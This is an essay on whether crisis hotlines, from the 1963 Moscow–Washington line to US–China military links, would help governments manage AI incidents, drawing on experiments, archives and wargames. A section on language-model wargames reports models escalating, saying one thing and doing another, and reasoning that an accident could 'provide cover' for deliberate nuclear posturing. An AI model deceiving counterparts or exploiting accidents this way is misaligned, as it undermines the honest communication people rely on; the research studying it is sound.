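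The experiment had only 16 challengers, all students. Everyone played the silent version first, so learning could explain part of the drop, although Tingley and Walter found that behavior hardly changed while the silent version was repeated. Even so, a fall of 45 percentage points seriously weakens the claim that rivals ignore free messages. The first serious AI incident between two governments might resemble the first round, since neither will have seen how the other behaves in such an incident. But Washington and Beijing have watched each other for decades and may see their situation as closer to the eighth round.

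A government also has more reason to be suspicious of a reassurance than a challenger has to be suspicious of a threat. If the reassurance is false, believing it may leave the government open to a second attack, whereas a challenger who believes a false threat misses a chance to make some money.

Survey experiments could cheaply test whether people believe a rival's private assurances by telling officials or voters about an incident and varying what the other government said in private. None seems to have tested an assurance that an AI accident was unintended. The closest work is on threats. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Schwartz and Horowitz that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because humans have less control over them. People might also find "we didn't order this" easier to believe about an AI agent than about a missile crew,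 but that is a guess.

### Private messages in the Berlin crisis

The best evidence on a real government comes from archives, not experiments. In *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, Katagiri and Min (2018) studied the Berlin crisis of 1958–63, when the Soviet Union repeatedly threatened to end Western access to West Berlin. They gathered more than 18,000 declassified documents and trained a statistical model to find passages that expressed Soviet willingness to use force.

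Katagiri and Min took the private statements from State Department telegrams and the public ones from American transcripts of broadcasts and press releases. They also identified 91 hostile acts from newspaper reports, mostly soldiers stopping military convoys. They then checked whether more White House documents expressed concern about Soviet resolve in weeks with more of these statements and acts.

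About 2.5 such White House documents appeared in an average week. The table shows how much one more signal eventually added, counting only statements by senior Soviet officials as signals.

| One more... | Increase in White House documents expressing concern |
|---|---|
| Hostile act | 12–15% |
| Private threat | 5–8% |
| Public threat | 2–3%, too small to tell from zero |

The White House paid most attention to Soviet actions, as skeptics would expect. But private statements had about half the effect of actions, and they mattered more than public statements, even though many theorists count public commitments among the costly signals. The figures come from an April 2018 draft, and Katagiri and Min report the same ranking in the published article.

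Katagiri and Min's explanation is that public statements are noisy, because leaders address several audiences at once and there are thousands of statements to read. Even a dramatic public act can be misread. When the Nixon administration put American forces on high alert during the 1973 Middle East war to show resolve, many Soviet leaders thought it was trying to distract Americans from Watergate.

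A private threat from a senior official had roughly three times the effect of the average private threat. The Berlin figures suggest that the White House might pay less attention to messages between civilian agencies, the channel Elmgren and Koh prefer.

The study has two serious limits as evidence about hotlines. It measured how much threats raised American concern, so it doesn't show whether a reassurance would have lowered it. The threats also weren't random, so events in Berlin could have caused both a Soviet threat and American worry in the same week. The results mostly held when Katagiri and Min used the previous week's statements instead, which reduces this second problem but doesn't rule it out.

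### Wargames with language models as players

Since 2024, researchers have also simulated crises in which language models play the governments. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put eight imaginary nations under the control of one of five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. On each of 14 turns, a nation could send unlimited private or public messages and take up to three other actions, from trade deals to nuclear strikes. All five models escalated, and most did so even in a scenario that began without conflict. Being able to communicate was therefore not enough to prevent escalation among these models, but because the nations could send messages throughout, the results don't show whether they would have escalated more if they couldn't communicate.

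Payne's wargame is more useful here because he recorded what the players said separately from what they did. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 nuclear crises against each other and against copies of themselves. On each of 329 turns, both players announced an intended action and then chose a real one, which could differ. The announced and real actions matched about 70% of the time.

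Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time when they were low on the escalation ladder, but when it chose more serious actions, it usually went further than it had said it would. Its opponents could see this record and still failed to adjust.

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually said it would show restraint and then did. Its opponents believed it, concluded that they could escalate safely, and beat it in all four games. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, peaceful messages prevent an arms race when truly aggressive governments are rare. But nearly all of Payne's players were aggressive, and none of them chose any of the eight available concessions in 21 games.

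Payne also built in accidents by occasionally replacing a player's chosen action with a more escalatory one. Only that player knew that the action was unintended. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games, and rivals couldn't tell them from deliberate moves. A hotline could let a player explain an accident, but players sometimes saw an advantage in keeping quiet. In one game, Claude's reasoning was that its accident might "provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing". In another, Gemini chose to exploit the reckless image its accident had created. Hotline proponents usually assume that a government will want to explain its accidents, but it may not want to in a contest over territory.

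It is doubtful how far these results apply to people. A study that Payne cites compared language models with national security experts in a US–China crisis and found the models significantly more aggressive. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) notes that crisis bargaining often requires leaders to see the opponent's side or to slow down until tempers cool, and questions whether current models are suited to this. Newer models have also replaced all those used in these games. Payne's results are more useful for identifying how a hotline could fail than for estimating how often it would.

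Wargames with human players avoid some of these problems, but players in the largest recent series have no rival to talk to. More than 600 people have played the Hoover Institution's crisis wargame since 2018, in teams of four to six that act as a national security cabinet. Each team plans its response to two scenarios on its own.

### The trial that nobody seems to have run

The obvious experiment is a wargame that runs the same crisis many times, with a hotline in only half the games. Founders Pledge, where Ruhl works, looked for such a wargame and found none, and none seems to have appeared since. It had sorted the declassified hotline messages from the 1967 Six-Day War by purpose, but that can't show how the crisis would have gone without the hotline.

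Founders Pledge therefore proposed a trial that would randomly assign officials or ordinary people to one of two versions of a simulated nuclear crisis. Teams could talk over a hotline in one version, while in the other the line had failed and they had to guess each other's intentions from their actions. Recruiting players from both countries would also make the game a kind of Track 2 dialogue (talks between unofficial experts or former officials).

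To test an AI hotline, the game would also have to vary the truth. In some games, an AI agent would escape by accident and damage the other side's power grid. In others, the first team would have ordered the attack and could lie about it. The second team would say how likely it thought an accident was, both before and after any call, and then decide whether to retaliate. Here is how one might read the results:

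| With a line, compared with no line | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Less retaliation after accidents, about the same after attacks | Receivers can tell honest messages from lies well enough for the line to help |
| Less retaliation after both | The line calms crises but also protects attackers |
| No change in beliefs or retaliation | The skeptics are right that the messages don't matter |
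| Teams deploy riskier AI agents before any incident | The moral-hazard objection is right |

The second result would be the hardest to interpret because, as in the power-grid example, whether holding back every time is the right choice depends on how common attacks are and how much harm each error does. Researchers would have to report both.

If 60% of teams retaliated without a line and 40% with one, the trial would need about 95 crises with a line and 95 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Founders Pledge estimated that an event with 100 to 200 players would cost $25,000 to $50,000. With two teams of five per crisis, it could hold 10 to 20 crises, so the whole trial might cost between $250,000 and $1 million. A cheaper version with a handful of games could still be worth running, but according to an article in War on the Rocks, experimental wargames on that scale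 show trends in players' behavior and can't support statistical analysis.

Even a large trial could not easily reproduce what happens between a message and a decision. Players know that they are in a game, lose nothing if the power grid fails, and answer when the other side calls. They also have only one crisis to think about, while real leaders have many other concerns. Katagiri and Min count 172 US National Security Council meetings between 1958 and November 1963, of which only 13 explicitly discussed Germany or Berlin. A more realistic game would route messages through busy staff, give the leader other problems to deal with, and let the other team decide not to answer.

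## Whether older hotlines were used when it mattered

In past crises, some governments have sent several hotline messages in a morning, while others have left the line unused or refused to answer. Proponents usually cite the Moscow–Washington hotline. *Hotline Diplomacy is No Cold War Relic*, an opinion piece in The National Interest, claims that the line was useful several times during the Cold War. Skeptics cite the unused lines and unanswered calls. Both sides have real examples, though some of the best-known ones rest on very little evidence.

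### How the Moscow–Washington hotline came about

Schelling proposed a direct line between the American and Soviet leaders in 1958, as did Jess Gorkin, the editor of the American magazine Parade. *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) reports that both Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev were interested. The United States formally proposed a link in April 1962, but the negotiations stalled.

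During the Cuban missile crisis that October, Khrushchev broadcast one reply to Kennedy on Radio Moscow instead of waiting for diplomats to deliver it. The Americans repeated their proposal in December, the two governments signed an agreement in June 1963, and the line opened on August 30.

The usual channels were slow, and Kennedy found it hard to believe anything that came through them because Khrushchev had falsely promised not to put missiles in Cuba. Simon and Simon (2020), in *Trusting through the Moscow-Washington hotline*, argue that the two sides therefore needed a fast channel that nobody had yet used to deceive.

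The planners chose text because they feared a phone call would lead to outbursts, clumsy phrasing and bad translations. Balliet's review of experiments favors talking over writing, but the players in those experiments didn't need interpreters and didn't have nuclear weapons.

Sources disagree on the date of the U.S.-Soviet hotline's first real use. The Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* puts it in November 1963, when Kennedy was assassinated. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the Six-Day War calls a Soviet message of June 5, 1967, the first substantive one.

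### Twenty messages in six days

In May 1967, Egypt expelled UN peacekeepers from the Sinai Peninsula and closed Israel's route to the Red Sea. The United States backed Israel, and the Soviet Union backed Egypt and Syria. On May 28, President Lyndon Johnson appealed to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, through ordinary channels and got no answer. Neither leader used the hotline before war broke out.

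Israel attacked on June 5, and Kosygin sent his first message that afternoon, Moscow time. According to the State Department, 20 messages had gone over the line by June 10. Simon and Simon count 19 messages between the leaders and one telegram from the US secretary of state, which the Americans had already sent by another route. The Soviets began every exchange except one.

Founders Pledge classed 85.7% of the declassified messages as crisis management, 4.8% as threats or escalation, and 9.5% as mixed or unclear. These percentages match counts of 18, 1 and 2 out of 21, so the coding seems to include one item too many. Removing one from the largest group would change the percentages only slightly, to 85%, 5% and 10%.

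A bigger weakness is that the coding gives every message the same weight and records what the sender seemed to want, not what happened next. It is also hard to give each message a single purpose. Simon and Simon find that the Soviets used the line to pass on information, hide their intentions, gain time, bargain, assign blame and threaten, sometimes several at once in one message.

The clearest case of a hotline reassurance having an effect came on June 6, after Egypt and the Soviet press falsely said that American forces were taking part in the war. American diplomats had already complained, with little effect. Johnson then complained over the hotline and suggested that Kosygin check the facts, since "you know where our carriers are". Moscow asked its ships in the Mediterranean whether American planes had joined the fighting. They had not, and the accusation disappeared from the Soviet media.

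So the same complaint worked better over the hotline than through the embassy. But Kosygin had never believed the story himself, and his navy could check it. The theory of cheap talk predicts that a rival would accept this kind of message. Kosygin also didn't tell Johnson about the inquiry, so American diplomats kept refuting a charge Moscow had already dropped.

The line contributed much less to that day's ceasefire agreement, which diplomats negotiated at the United Nations in New York. About eight hours after Johnson set out his terms to Kosygin, the Soviet ambassador to the UN accepted a simpler ceasefire. Johnson's advisers decided to take advantage of this rather than hold to his earlier terms, according to a note to the State Department's *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin*.

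On June 8, Israeli planes and boats attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty. Johnson used the hotline to tell Kosygin what had happened and that the American forces heading for the scene were only going to investigate. Without this message, Moscow might have thought the United States was entering the war. Kosygin first learned of the attack from it, passed Johnson's assurance on to Egypt, and told Johnson he had done so. Secretary of State Dean Rusk told senators that the line had been invented for this purpose, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Senate Foreign Relations Committee Sessions*.

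The Liberty message is a good precedent for an AI hotline because the Americans quickly explained a military movement that the Soviets could easily have misread. But the Americans also sent the same news through the two embassies, so the hotline may have saved only time, and nobody knows what the Soviets would have done in the meantime.

On June 10, Israel was advancing into Syria despite the ceasefire. Kosygin warned that if the fighting didn't stop within hours, the Soviet Union would take the necessary steps, "including military". CIA director Richard Helms recalled in the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* that Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador to Moscow, was at the White House that morning and checked the Russian text to make sure the word "military" was really there. Undersecretary of State Nicholas Katzenbach left the meeting early to press the Israeli ambassador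 for a ceasefire.

Johnson also moved the US Sixth Fleet closer to Syria, but he made no threats on the hotline. He told Kosygin that Israel was about to stop and asked him to contact the Syrian government, because the United States no longer had an embassy there. Kosygin did so, and the fighting ended that day.

Scholars disagree about whether the line helped. Desmond Ball, an Australian defense scholar, thought the exchange might have prevented a clash between the superpowers. Miller (2020), in *Nuclear Hotlines*, considers it a dangerous moment when the hotline "intensified the crisis". He also points out that Israel had finished capturing the Golan Heights and was ready to stop anyway.

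According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Thompson recalled that some senior officials later wondered whether they should have let the Israelis go on to Damascus. This suggests they thought American pressure had mattered. If so, the hotline message that most changed events in 1967 was a threat, which is quite different from what proponents of an AI hotline have in mind.

The exchange also moved faster than other sources of information. That day, a Soviet intelligence officer had orders to use a lunch with an American official to find out how Washington would react if the Soviet Union intervened. By the time they met, it was too late for the answer to matter.

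Britain provides a rare comparison, because its line to Moscow was not yet working. In July, Prime Minister Harold Wilson told Parliament that he and Kosygin had still exchanged frequent messages through the ambassador (Hansard, 1967). Wilson had just explained why the line was late, so he had a reason to play down its importance. Britain was also less likely than the United States to fight the Soviet Union. Still, his answer shows that leaders could exchange messages in that crisis without a hotline, though perhaps not as quickly.

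### Later uses and silences

The next known use came in 1971, during the war between India and Pakistan. Henry Kissinger, then President Nixon's national security adviser, wrote in his memoirs that he and an aide had drafted a hotline message to Moscow "to keep up the pressure". Miller says the line's creators had not intended it for this purpose. President Carter later used the line to push for arms talks and, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, to send what he called his toughest message.

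In October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev exchanged 30 messages that month, only eight of them by hotline, according to Simon and Simon. Ordinary channels were faster by then. The two leaders didn't use the hotline even for their most dangerous exchange. On October 24, Brezhnev wrote that the Soviet Union might send troops alone if Israel kept fighting. The United States put its forces on high alert, and Brezhnev waited eight hours for a reply.

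A hotline message could have cleared up the Soviet suspicion that the alert was a distraction from Watergate, but the White House wanted to show resolve and had little interest in calming Moscow. Two days later, Brezhnev used the hotline again to ask Nixon to keep his promises. In the last message of the crisis, Nixon reported that Israel had let supplies through to an Egyptian army it had surrounded.

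In November 1983, the Soviet Union mistook a NATO exercise called Able Archer for possible preparations for an attack. Neither side is known to have used the hotline at the time. If American leaders didn't realize how alarmed Moscow was, they had no reason to reassure it. The Soviets could have asked about the exercise, but a government that suspects a surprise attack may not want to reveal what it has noticed.

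A more encouraging but poorly documented story dates from December 28, 1984, when the Soviet Union is said to have used the hotline to warn the United States that it had launched a missile by mistake. The missile seemed to be heading for Hamburg but came down in Finland. If true, this would be an almost perfect example of a hotline preventing a disaster. It shouldn't count for much, though, because the account apparently goes back to a British tabloid, and Founders Pledge looked into it and found little historical evidence.

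In 2016, President Obama sent President Putin a warning about Russian interference in the American election. Simon and Simon cite a newspaper report that he used the hotline. According to other accounts, the message went over a separate link for cyber incidents, which the two countries had set up in 2013. If the second version is right, a channel for technical warnings carried an accusation against the other government. Elmgren and Koh want to keep such accusations off an AI hotline, but a president angry about a cyberattack may use whatever line is available.

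The South Asian case is probably the most troubling for proponents. In March 2022, India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan, and Pakistan prepared to strike back. The two countries had hotlines between their directors of military operations and between their foreign ministries. Hotlines are meant for explaining this kind of mistake, but reportedly neither country used one. Pakistan did not retaliate, which shows that rivals can get through an accident without a call, though it would be unwise to rely on that good fortune.

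North and South Korea have far more lines than most rivals. The Arms Control Association lists 33 through the border village of Panmunjom, with five for daily contact, 21 for negotiations and seven for transport and commerce. North Korea has repeatedly stopped answering when relations got worse. In February 2016, for example, it stopped after South Korea closed a jointly run industrial park in response to a missile test, and it didn't answer again until January 2018.

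IST's *Atlas of Crisis Communications Nuclear States* (2022) says that the Korean lines show the value of hotlines "across many levels of conflict". (IST is a think tank developing its own crisis communication system.) The lines may well be valuable for everyday business, but a line that goes dead whenever tension rises isn't much use in an emergency. Pyongyang also hangs up to show anger, and the South notices at once because the two sides normally talk every day.

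Only the Korean case clearly fits the skeptics' claim that nobody will answer. Nixon and Brezhnev had faster ways to write to each other in 1973, and there is no sign that anyone tried to call in 1983 or 2022. An AI hotline could fail in any of these ways. Regular drills might help if officials forget about the line or don't know when to use it, but they wouldn't persuade a government that has decided not to talk.

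### What the record cannot show

Neither government has published a full list of the times it used the Moscow–Washington hotline. Simon and Simon know of 11 episodes during the Cold War. The public record can also be wrong for a long time. JTA's *'Reader's Digest' Reports Kosygin Hot Line Pressure on Lbj During Six-day War* (1968) reported that a magazine article based on interviews with participants put the number of uses in the Six-Day War at five, but there are 20 declassified messages.

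Governments choose which documents to release, so it is unclear whether the public record overstates or understates how useful hotlines were. Governments might publish exchanges that make them look good, or keep the most successful exchanges secret because those involved sensitive weapons. Less is known about the Soviet side, so historians often have to infer Moscow's reasons from Western sources.

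Even with full archives, nobody could replay a crisis without the hotline, a problem that Ruhl raises. Comparing pairs of states that have a hotline with pairs that don't only partly solves this, because better relations may lead to both a hotline and a peaceful outcome. Suppose that hotlines have no effect, but that rivals whose relations are improving usually have one and settle 90% of their crises peacefully, while openly hostile rivals usually don't have one and settle 50%. Pairs with a hotline would still settle a larger share of their crises peacefully.

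| Relations | Crises with a hotline | Settled peacefully | Crises without a hotline | Settled peacefully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving | 80 | 72 | 20 | 18 |
| Hostile | 20 | 10 | 80 | 40 |
| **All** | **100** | **82** | **100** | **58** |

Rivals with a hotline would settle 82% of their crises and rivals without one only 58%, even though the hotline made no difference. The bias could also make hotlines look useless, because governments may build them where they most fear a war. In Miller's survey, all but one of the agreements involved at least one nuclear-armed state.

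To estimate how often hotlines prevent wars, a researcher would have to compare similar crises between similarly hostile states, and there are probably too few for that. The details of single cases, such as the inquiry that followed Johnson's complaint, are therefore more informative than any success rate, since they can show that a message had an effect.

### Usefulness or prestige

Hotlines have spread widely since 1963, but this may not mean that they work. France got its own line to Moscow in 1966, Britain followed in 1967, and dozens of governments and ministries have since been connected. Clingendael's *The Origins, Use and Development of Hot Line Diplomacy* (2006) argues that states have increasingly valued hotlines more for the prestige they bring than for their usefulness in a crisis. The British even tried to join the original American–Soviet arrangement as a third partner.

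If prestige were the main motive, leaders would probably announce hotlines at summits, set them up with friends as well as rivals, and then rarely use them. Some cases fit this pattern well. The United States and India agreed on a line during Obama's visit in 2015, although they had no real history of military conflict. One of his advisers called it a secure line between close partners and said it wasn't for managing crises. India and China agreed on a line between their leaders in 2010, but Miller found it still seemed to be pending ten years later because the two countries couldn't settle the details.

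Other cases are hard to explain by prestige alone. Washington and Moscow have modernized their hotline three times, adding satellite links, then fax, then email, which is a lot of effort for something purely symbolic. In Syria, where both had forces, their militaries seem to have used a separate line regularly to avoid each other. The two sides also agreed on a new line early in the war in Ukraine, when relations were terrible and neither could have gained much prestige from it.

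Both motives are probably at work, and a government that wants a hotline for show may still be glad to have it later. Governments may also copy each other's hotlines because they are cheap and seem sensible, without knowing whether they work. Whatever the motive, the number of hotlines is poor evidence of their value, and two presidents announcing a new AI channel at a summit is poor evidence of that channel's value.

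### What using the line signals

By the late 1960s, the Moscow–Washington hotline was no longer faster than other channels, but the leaders kept using it. Several scholars have concluded that the choice of channel itself conveys urgency or goodwill.

Simon and Simon go further. They argue that the hotline has become a shared symbol of trust, which allows two suspicious leaders to behave for a while as if they trusted each other. They expect this to work under three conditions:

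- Both leaders see the situation as a crisis.
- The messages stay private and pass only between the leaders.
- The leaders have no solid personal trust to rely on.

The 1973 crisis fits the third condition quite well. Brezhnev and Nixon had become friendly over the previous two years, and Brezhnev at first wrote through ordinary channels. He turned to the hotline when Israel broke the ceasefire and he began to doubt that Nixon was being honest with him.

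Simon and Simon studied only the crises of 1967 and 1973, both of which the superpowers resolved together. They acknowledge that choosing cases with the same outcome is normally a mistake, but defend it as a way to find possible causes early in a research program. That is reasonable, but the two cases can't show that the hotline makes cooperation more likely. Showing that would also require crises in which leaders used the line and still failed to cooperate. The Carter years come closer to providing such evidence. Simon and Simon later found that when Carter kept breaking the line's unwritten rules, Brezhnev eventually began to break them too.

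They also interpret Kosygin's first message in 1967 inconsistently. In their earlier article, they found no urgency in it and suspected that the Soviet leadership had written it before the war to gain time for the Arab armies. It mentioned only Israel and Egypt, although Syria and Jordan had been fighting for hours. In the later article, they treated the same message as the start of Kosygin's more trusting behavior. If the message can be read as either a trick or a gesture of trust, its wording isn't strong evidence of either.

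Game theory gives another reason for doubt, because a deceiver would use the hotline if leaders believed messages simply because they came over it. That trust could last only while both sides feared spoiling it. Simon and Simon themselves find the trust fragile. In both wars, Israel kept fighting after the Americans had promised a ceasefire, and Soviet confidence in the president soon faded.

The more modest claim, that using the line signals urgency, is easier to accept. A leader who writes personally to a rival about a trivial matter will get less of the rival's attention next time.

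This kind of signal depends on top leaders using the line themselves, and only rarely. Elmgren and Koh's AI channel would connect civilian agencies and carry routine messages. That should make it quicker and better informed, but a notice on it would not by itself show that the matter was grave. The two governments could address this by agreeing on a special category of alert that goes straight to both leaders and using it very sparingly.

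## Why calls from Washington to Beijing have gone unanswered

Skeptics who say that nobody would answer an AI hotline are usually thinking of China. In five crises between 1999 and 2023, American officials tried to reach the Chinese side and were refused, or got no useful answer for hours or days. But China doesn't always refuse, since a Chinese general took two American calls at tense moments in 2020 and 2021. The Americans also used quite different channels, and in some of these crises nobody is known to have tried a hotline.

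### Five crises

On May 8, 1999, Beijing time, American forces mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's war against Yugoslavia. Jiang Zemin wouldn't take Bill Clinton's call afterward, although the two presidents had a secure phone link. Clinton had used it in 1998 to ask Jiang to help dissuade Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons, as Kevin Chen recounts in a 2023 commentary for RSIS, a Singapore research school.

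Clinton publicly expressed regret on the day of the bombing and wrote to Jiang on May 9, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The Los Angeles Times' *Clinton Calls Kosovo Crisis 'Crucial Test'* reported that the Chinese ambassador told the White House on May 13 that Jiang was ready to talk. The presidents spoke on the night of May 14, six days after the bombing, according to the ministry's *Chinese and U.S. Presidents Held Phone Conference* (2000). In testimony posted by the USC US-China Institute, an American official called the delay "inexplicable".

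The next crisis is harder to reconstruct. On April 1, 2001, a Chinese fighter jet and an American EP-3 surveillance plane collided over the South China Sea, killing the Chinese pilot. The EP-3 made an emergency landing at a base on the Chinese island of Hainan, and China held its 24 crew members for 11 days.

Joseph Prueher, the American ambassador, started calling the Chinese foreign ministry on the Sunday morning of the collision. He recalls in The Wire China's *Eleven Days, Part I* (2026) that he heard nothing until about 9 p.m. But in an interview published as ADST's *A U.S.-Chinese Mid-Air Collision and the Letter of Two Sorries* (2016), Darryl Johnson, then at the State Department, remembered the first meeting starting at 7 p.m. The Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (2001) puts the collision at 9:07 a.m., so the ministry took roughly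 ten to twelve hours after it to respond.

Even then the Americans learned little. In The Wire China's *Eleven Days, Part II* (2026), embassy official Jim Moriarty says the Chinese took three days to respond properly. American officials first saw the crew around midnight on April 3. Secretary of State Colin Powell couldn't reach Vice Premier Qian Qichen by phone because Qian was traveling with Jiang in Latin America, so Powell and Qian exchanged letters. In The Wire China's *The Hainan Spy Plane Crisis* (2026), national security adviser Condoleezza Rice recalls that she finally reached her counterpart at a barbecue in Argentina after local officials took a phone to him.

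Sources disagree about whether President George W. Bush also tried to call. Michael Green, who worked on Asia at the White House at the time, says in The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* (2023) that Bush made 12 attempts to reach Jiang. A 2021 article in The Wire China gives about the same number and cites Bush's memoir, *Decision Points*. But the memoir's passage on the collision gives no number. Bush writes that he "connected with" Jiang in Chile after days of trying, and a little later in the book he writes that he couldn't get Jiang on the phone that year.

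Reports from 2001 give a different account. Three days after the standoff ended, CNN's *Bush Relaxes at End of U.S.-China Standoff* (2001) reported that the presidents had never spoken by phone. According to his aides, Bush had asked early on whether he should call, and his advisers thought a call might escalate the situation. "You can only play that card once," Rice told him. A Newsweek article, as summarized in Digital Journal, also says that Bush and his aides discussed the hotline and decided a call would be premature.

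The 2001 reports are probably closer to the truth, because they were written within days of the events and Bush's memoir is imprecise about other details. He says he wrote the letter that secured the crew's release, but Prueher signed it. Aides did have a reason to hide a snub, and Dennis Wilder, who ran the CIA's analysis of China, remembers the White House being frustrated that Jiang wouldn't get on the phone. Someone may therefore have tried to arrange a call later in the crisis. But the well-documented failed calls came from Prueher, Powell, Rice and their staff over ordinary lines. The crisis is good evidence that Chinese ministries didn't answer, but weak evidence about the presidential hotline.

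Washington hoped to do better with the Defense Telephone Link of 2008. One capital requests a call or video conference, the other agrees, staff set a time, and senior officials talk over encrypted lines. According to Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline*, the agreement gives the other side 48 hours or more to respond but does not stop officials from talking immediately. This differs from the common claim, which Elmgren and Koh also make, that the link needs 48 hours' notice.

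David Sedney, who negotiated the agreement for the Pentagon, told Fortune that Chinese staff picked up test calls and thanked the Americans for holiday greetings. When a call was about something sensitive, they promised to check with their leaders, and then nothing happened. In March 2009, Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship, and a Pentagon adviser recalls that the phone "just rang". It took about 24 hours for officials to talk.

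The two sides used the link only four times up to 2014, according to *Thinking Strategically About Sino-American Crisis Management Mechanisms* (Stokes and Cooper, 2020). China also cut it twice for long periods to protest American actions. But the Chinese military once used it to request a call with the head of the US Navy after American operations in the South China Sea, so it evidently saw some use for the link.

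The other three cases come from *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026). In 2016, a Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone. The Americans radioed the ship to ask for it back, and the crew acknowledged the messages but ignored them. Neither side seems to have used the Defense Telephone Link.

In August 2022, Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which China claims. Neither Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin nor General Mark Milley, the top American military officer, could reach his Chinese counterpart. China also suspended a range of dialogues, and the two governments did not agree to resume them until November.

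In February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Within hours, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a call over the Defense Telephone Link. China's defense minister, Wei Fenghe, declined, and five days later his ministry said the reason was that Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere". Wilder says President Biden also asked many times for contact with Xi Jinping during the episode and never got it. The two governments didn't agree to reopen military channels until that November.

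### The calls that got through

In the fall of 2020, Chinese officials feared that President Trump would start a crisis with China to help himself in the coming election. Milley used the Defense Telephone Link to tell his counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, that this would not happen. He called Li again after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021 to say the American government was stable and wouldn't attack China. That call lasted more than an hour, according to RSIS.

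Freeman and McFarland count the 2020 call as a success and partly credit Track 2 contacts who had told the Pentagon what was worrying Beijing. Li clearly listened, but it is less clear how far he believed Milley. Milley was giving an unverified assurance about his own side's intentions, which game theorists would tell Li to discount.

Milley's calls to Beijing got through in 2020 and 2021 but not in 2022. The caller was the same each time and China's political system didn't change much in between, so something about the situation must have mattered.

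### Waiting for the leadership to decide

The simplest explanation for the silence is that Chinese officials aren't allowed to speak until their leaders have decided what to say. Freeman and McFarland describe a system in which orders flow down more easily than information flows up, and in which a junior official who talks directly to a foreign government risks accusations of foreign influence. The leaders can take days to consult one another. Chinese contacts have told Wilder that their system doesn't allow the "free play" that a spontaneous call requires.

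During the 2001 crisis, Johnson says, the foreign ministry seemed to have no equivalent of the State Department's 24-hour operations center, and most senior leaders were out of town planting trees for Arbor Day. When Jiang later left for Latin America, the process nearly stopped because he hadn't delegated it to anyone.

Admiral Dennis Blair, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, learned more at a seminar in Beijing several years later. Officials in the capital had received five reports from Hainan, each different, from sources including the navy, the army, the Communist Party and the provincial governor. Chinese participants told him that they simply hadn't worked out what to do, and proudly presented a new system for managing crises.

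The defense minister's weak position adds to the problem. The Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC’s Selective Use of Military Hotlines* explains that Dong Jun, the minister in 2024, did not belong to the Central Military Commission, which controls China's armed forces, so his job was mostly military diplomacy. A minister in that position can't order the navy to stop when an American defense secretary calls. The article also says that Chinese officers are reluctant to start a conversation without explicit permission from political leaders, and that each stage of arranging a call needs its own approval.

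These reasons explain delay better than refusal. If Chinese officials need three days to decide, they should be able to call back on the fourth. But in 2023, China gave a political reason for declining and kept refusing for months. The new crisis system that Blair heard about also doesn't seem to have made Beijing more willing to talk.

### Silence as leverage

Chinese scholars have described the refusals as deliberate. Wang Xue of Nanjing University, quoted by the Jamestown Foundation, writes that China refuses or delays calls "to demonstrate resolve and exert pressure to prevent accidental escalation". On this view, an American official who can't get through will worry about what China might do next and become more careful.

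Hu Bo of Peking University argues that major powers manage crises to prevent incidents at sea, but also to limit the adversary with little effort and keep their own forces free to act. He also notes that the United States and the Soviet Union were roughly equal in military power, while China is weaker than the United States. Freeman and McFarland take this to mean that China can't safely be as open in a crisis. They also cite Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University, who says that Beijing puts building and concealing its ability to retaliate ahead of reassuring others.

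These scholars do not speak for the government, and they are not opposed to all hotlines. Hu Bo has himself proposed a new line between American and Chinese regional commanders, and another Chinese author, Liu Mei, wants one between the coast guards. Both lines would connect people who deal with ships and planes directly.

China's dealings with its neighbors also suggest that it uses hotlines selectively. It has left calls from the Philippines unanswered during periods of bad relations, but agreed to a new naval hotline with Vietnam when the two countries were on good terms. At least six hotlines connect local Chinese and Indian commanders along the disputed border, where their soldiers have fought each other. The Jamestown Foundation describes these as the only Chinese hotlines that work immediately, without the 48-hour procedure.

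### Seatbelts for speeders

Chinese leaders reportedly also believe that a hotline protects the United States from the consequences of its own provocations. Freeman and McFarland sum up this moral-hazard argument as "seatbelts for speeders", meaning that drivers who feel safer will drive faster.

Suppose a surveillance patrol near the Chinese coast is worth 1 unit to Washington and carries a 2% risk of a crisis that would do Washington 60 units of harm. The expected harm is 1.2 units, more than the patrol is worth, so Washington doesn't fly it. If a hotline would reduce the harm from a crisis to 40 units, the expected harm falls to 0.8 and Washington flies the patrol. For every 100 such patrols, the hotline leads to about two crises that would not otherwise have happened.

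But this example uses a patrol that was only just not worth flying. Washington would fly a patrol worth 3 with or without a hotline, and in that case the hotline only makes an accident less costly. A fairer test includes both kinds. Suppose that Washington is considering 100 patrols with values spread evenly between 0 and 4:

| | Without a hotline | With a hotline |
|---|---|---|
| **Washington flies patrols worth more than** | 1.2 | 0.8 |
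| **Patrols flown** | 70 | 80 |
| **Expected number of crises** | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| **Expected cost of crises to Washington** | 84 | 64 |

Crises become more common, as the Chinese argument predicts, but they do less damage in total. If the hotline also cuts Beijing's losses in each crisis by a third, Beijing's total losses fall too, as long as the number of crises rises by less than 50%. Beijing might still object to the hotline, because it dislikes the patrols themselves and there are now ten more of them.

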